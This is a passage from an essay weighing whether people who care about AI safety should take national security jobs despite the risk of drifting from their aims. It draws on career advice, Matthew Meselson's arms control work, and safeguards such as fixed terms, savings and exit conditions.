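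The risk may vary from year to year. The Union City police recruits changed a great deal in their first six months. If a recruit's chance of losing their aims is 20% in each of the first two years and 3% a year after that, the cumulative chance is 36% after two years but only about 50% after ten. In that case, a recruit whose aims have survived the first two years should probably stay, since they have already faced most of the risk and most of their influence is still to come.

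A faster route would also reduce the risk. In its guide to the policy landscape, 80,000 Hours says that strong performers in Congress can rise from intern to an influential policy role in two or three years. At 8% a year, the chance of loss over that time is 15% to 22%. Congress isn't a national security agency, but its armed services committees oversee the Pentagon.

### The case for going anyway

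The best argument for joining is that the person who would otherwise get the job may already think like the agency. If so, a recruit who comes to think like the agency does no more harm than that person would have. H is then close to zero, and joining is worthwhile even if drift is likely.

A comment on *Why More EAs Should Work in Government*, an essay for effective altruists, gives a reason to expect B to be large. The next-best applicant to an altruistic charity would also be trying to do as much good as possible, whereas the usual government hire would concentrate on whatever the performance review measures and wouldn't risk their standing for a neglected problem.

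H probably isn't zero, though. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) considers the argument that someone else would do a harmful job anyway and doesn't find it strong. An employer's offer is some evidence that the person would do the work better than the runner-up, which is bad if the work is harmful. A recruit who had lost their aims might also keep their reputation in AI safety. They could then reassure outsiders about a program that ought to worry them, much as James Thomson had to reassure critics of the Vietnam War.

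Recruits also give up whatever they would have done instead. Another comment on the essay criticizes it for not naming the jobs effective altruists should leave. If a recruit's best alternative would do A amount of good, the chance of loss has to be below (B − A)/(B + H) for joining to be the better choice. If H equals B and the alternative is worth half of B, the limit falls from 50% to 25%. Someone with an 8% yearly risk passes that limit after three and a half years. A researcher with a promising project should therefore be harder to persuade than a recent graduate.

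Timing can be a reason to join, because someone who applies for a security clearance after an AI disaster will probably miss the decisions that follow it. 80,000 Hours points out that Congress passed the PATRIOT Act, which greatly expanded surveillance, about six weeks after the September 11 attacks. When COVID-19 struck, long-time biosecurity specialists very quickly became trusted advisers.

Insiders can also affect how well a policy works after it is adopted. Congress passed major opioid laws in 2016 and 2018, but opioid deaths kept rising through 2022, partly because the laws mainly addressed prescriptions while illegal fentanyl was driving the increase. A rule about AI could become outdated even faster, and the officials who apply it may be the first to notice.

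### What career advisers say now

80,000 Hours currently recommends AI policy work in the US government to people who are well suited to it, but warns that the risk of accidentally doing harm is higher than in most other AI governance careers. For example, an official might associate AI safety with one political camp, or give the impression that the government is managing a risk when it isn't. The other main downside it discusses is burnout, and it doesn't list value drift.

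80,000 Hours has recommended few roles in defense, but its guide to the policy landscape names Defense among the especially promising departments. This could make sense if the department has great influence over AI but offers few jobs in which a newcomer could use that influence well.

The omission of value drift is odd because 80,000 Hours does warn about it at AI companies. Some people it consulted advised against working there because colleagues might change a person's mind for reasons the person wouldn't endorse. 80,000 Hours thought a person's views were unlikely to reverse completely, since leading companies seemed at least somewhat concerned about the risks. It added that colleagues might also have good arguments. It says many other workplaces are less likely to change someone's values in this way, and its suggested alternatives include the American and British government testing centers.

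That is plausible for a center that employs many safety researchers, but less so for the Pentagon, whose leaders have publicly attacked the AI safety movement. 80,000 Hours offers its judgment rather than measurements, and no study appears to have compared the two kinds of employer.

### One summer at the arms control agency

Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who later investigated the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak, gained inside knowledge without a long government career. In the summer of 1963, he took a temporary post at the new US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. In *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, a Statecraft interview he gave at 94, he says he went because his laboratory was running well without him, a friend had a beautiful house in Washington, and he thought he might meet a nice lady.

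In his telling, the agency asked him to work on nuclear weapons in Europe. He knew nothing about them, so he asked to study chemical and biological weapons instead. (In 1969 he told senators only that he had been assigned to chemical and biological weapons.) He had a top secret clearance and went to the CIA to find out what other countries were doing. The CIA had suspicions but little hard knowledge.

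Then he visited Fort Detrick, the Army's biological weapons center in Maryland. A colonel showed him a building about seven stories high with fake windows, and said the Army made anthrax spores there. When Meselson asked why, the colonel said they would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson thought this was an excellent reason to stop. The United States could afford nuclear weapons and most countries couldn't, so it had nothing to gain from introducing a cheap alternative.

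Meselson wrote papers inside the agency, but little happened at first. After the summer he continued as a consultant while working at Harvard, where he was free to campaign. Harvard Magazine's *A celebration of Matthew Meselson* (2018) describes a 1967 letter he co-wrote to President Johnson, which 5,000 other scientists signed. The letter urged Johnson to review American policy on chemical and biological weapons and not to use them in Vietnam.

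In April 1969 he briefed senators at a closed hearing, which the Senate Foreign Relations Committee published two months later as *Chemical and Biological Warfare* (1969). He told the senators he was speaking "purely as a private citizen". He had written his statement at home, where he wasn't allowed to keep classified documents, and had put nothing secret in it. He also complained that secrecy had largely shielded the weapons programs from Congress and the public.

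Meselson also had the advantage of knowing Henry Kissinger. They used to eat lunch in the same Harvard building. After Nixon chose Kissinger as national security adviser, they ran into each other at Boston airport. Kissinger asked what he should do about "your thing", and Meselson offered to write him some papers.

Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969. A few months later he had to decide about toxins, which are poisons produced by living things that chemists can also make. In his paper for the president, Kissinger favored banning toxins only when they came from living things. Nixon banned them all, as Meselson had recommended. Kissinger later told Meselson that the only part of Meselson's paper that mattered to Nixon was a section on the president's credibility, which borrowed a line from a newspaper editorial.

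Meselson was a full-time official for one summer and had his greatest influence six years later, when he had a job the Army couldn't take away. Ashton Carter, a former defense secretary, said Meselson was more responsible than anyone else for the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans biological weapons.

But Meselson's situation was unusually favorable. He hadn't joined to prevent a catastrophe, so he had no such aim to lose, and the agency he joined was meant to work on arms control. The armed services had shown little interest in buying biological weapons, so Nixon gave up little. Nixon also faced public pressure, especially after an apparent nerve gas accident killed about 6,000 sheep in Utah in 1968. Meselson advises others to go straight to the top, but he doubts he could have done so without knowing Kissinger. Despite his independence, he was wrong about Sverdlovsk at first.

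### What the safeguards cost

Recruits can arrange several kinds of protection before they start, though nobody appears to have tested any of them on officials in national security agencies. Evidence from other settings gives some support to fixed terms and sympathetic colleagues, and a few cases support having a job to return to. The case for savings, written predictions, exit conditions and dissent channels is mostly that they seem likely to help.

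Any of these safeguards can make colleagues trust a recruit less. Suppose one cuts the yearly risk that the recruit loses their aims from 8% to 4%, which lowers the ten-year risk from 57% to 34%, but also makes colleagues wary enough to halve the good the recruit can do. A recruit who had lost their aims would probably drop the safeguard, regain their colleagues' trust and do as much harm as they would have without it. If H was originally equal to B, the limit falls from 50% to 33%, so ten years, at 34%, is still slightly too long.

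Fixed terms are the best-supported way to reduce the risk. The Kansas medical students' idealism returned as graduation approached, and most of the draft lottery studies found little lasting change in men who had served for a limited time. If the risk is 8% a year, a two-year placement carries a total risk of about 15%. A fixed term protects recruits less if most of the pressure comes at the start. It also limits their influence, because colleagues have little reason to share a five-year plan with someone who will leave in the second year. It also helps to treat any extension as a new decision, because there will always be a good reason to stay for one more year.

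Having a job to return to makes it easier to disagree. Roy Woodruff, the Livermore weapons designer, could tell an angry energy secretary that he worked for the University of California. His case and Meselson's don't prove much, since people with secure jobs elsewhere may already be unusually confident. The choice of employer also matters. Collin Burns reportedly lost a government post because he had worked for Anthropic, and 80,000 Hours warns that governments may worry about a candidate's history at an AI company, especially if the candidate still owns part of it. A university post would raise fewer suspicions, but the university may not hold it open for long.

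Savings would let a recruit resign without first finding another job, though they only help someone who still wants to leave. 80,000 Hours advises people at AI companies to be financially ready to quit, because high pay leads some of them to stay longer than they think they should. Government salaries create less of that temptation, but they make it harder to save. Someone who spends $6,000 a month and saves $1,000 needs three years to put aside six months' expenses, so it is better to save before joining. Colleagues are unlikely to notice or mind, unless the savings are in AI company shares.

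There is better evidence that companions matter. In two military studies, randomly assigned companions affected people's attitudes toward race or gender. A reader of *Concrete ways to reduce risks of value drift* described a similar experience after leaving a charity to train as a nurse practitioner. The new classmates mainly shared a desire to live comfortably and "help people". The reader avoided telling them that one more clinician makes less difference than most people think, and gradually came to want to spend more on appearances.

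A colleague with a clearance and similar aims could read the same secret report and disagree about what it means, which outside friends can't do. Two people in one office might both adopt its views, though, so a colleague in another agency would be a better check if the rules on access allow it. The group could also look like a faction, and since the Pentagon's attacks on effective altruism, regular lunches with known sympathizers might lose a recruit more trust than any other safeguard would. *Concrete ways* also warns about groupthink, which is a reason to include someone who shares the recruit's aims but disagrees about China.

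The same post suggests writing letters to one's future self that list which changes of mind would be acceptable, such as those based on better information. It presents all its suggestions as tentative and mostly intuitive. Before taking the defense job, Ellen could have written down how likely she thought it was that China would put AI in charge of nuclear weapons within three years, and what evidence would change her mind. She could also have written that an office running 20 safety tests should never run fewer than 15. If the office then cut the number of tests by a tenth each year, the third cut would bring it below her limit.

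A letter written before the job contains no secrets, so Ellen could leave a copy with a friend. The friend couldn't assess her classified evidence, but could ask whether she had reread the letter. If her colleagues found out about the letter, they might wonder whether she was auditing them instead of working for them.

Exit conditions go further, because they commit the recruit to leave if something specific happens. They can do harm even when they work. Marginal Revolution's *Should You Resign?* (2026), a blog post about federal prosecutors who resigned over political pressure, argues that "every principled resignation is an adverse selection". An institution gets worse if only its good people leave. The post accepts that resigning can be a useful signal. A supervisor who knows about a recruit's exit conditions may also keep the recruit away from the most important work.

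Some officials leave on principle even after many years at an agency. *Should We Stay or Should We Go* (Clark, 2022) reports that more than a hundred federal officials left on principle during the first Trump administration. *Public servants with nearly 450 years of experience have resigned in protest*, an analysis by the watchdog group CREW, found about 70 public resignations during the second, at least nineteen of them by people who had spent a decade or longer at their agencies. We can't tell from these counts how many others had similar objections but stayed.

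The officials CREW counted also believed their superiors had asked them to do something illegal or contrary to their oath. Staff at an office that drops two safety tests a year face no such obvious moment. An exit condition should therefore name something easy to check, such as the office approving a system without any test for loss of control. It could require talking to a trusted colleague before resigning, in case staying would do more good.

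No good evidence shows that lawful channels for dissent, such as inspectors general and congressional committees, stop anyone's views from changing, although a written objection leaves a dated record. Using these channels can also be risky. Margo Schlanger warned that internal watchdogs who object too often lose their access. 80,000 Hours says that complaints inside AI companies often make no difference or backfire, and that criticism is more persuasive from someone who does their job very well. It advises people to be selective about what they object to.

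That is sensible advice, but it can lead into the effectiveness trap. Before joining, a recruit could choose a few issues they will always raise and tell the hiring manager what they are. Telling the manager would also answer some of the criticism of recruits who hide their aims. The agency might withdraw the offer, but that would happen before the recruit had given up another job.
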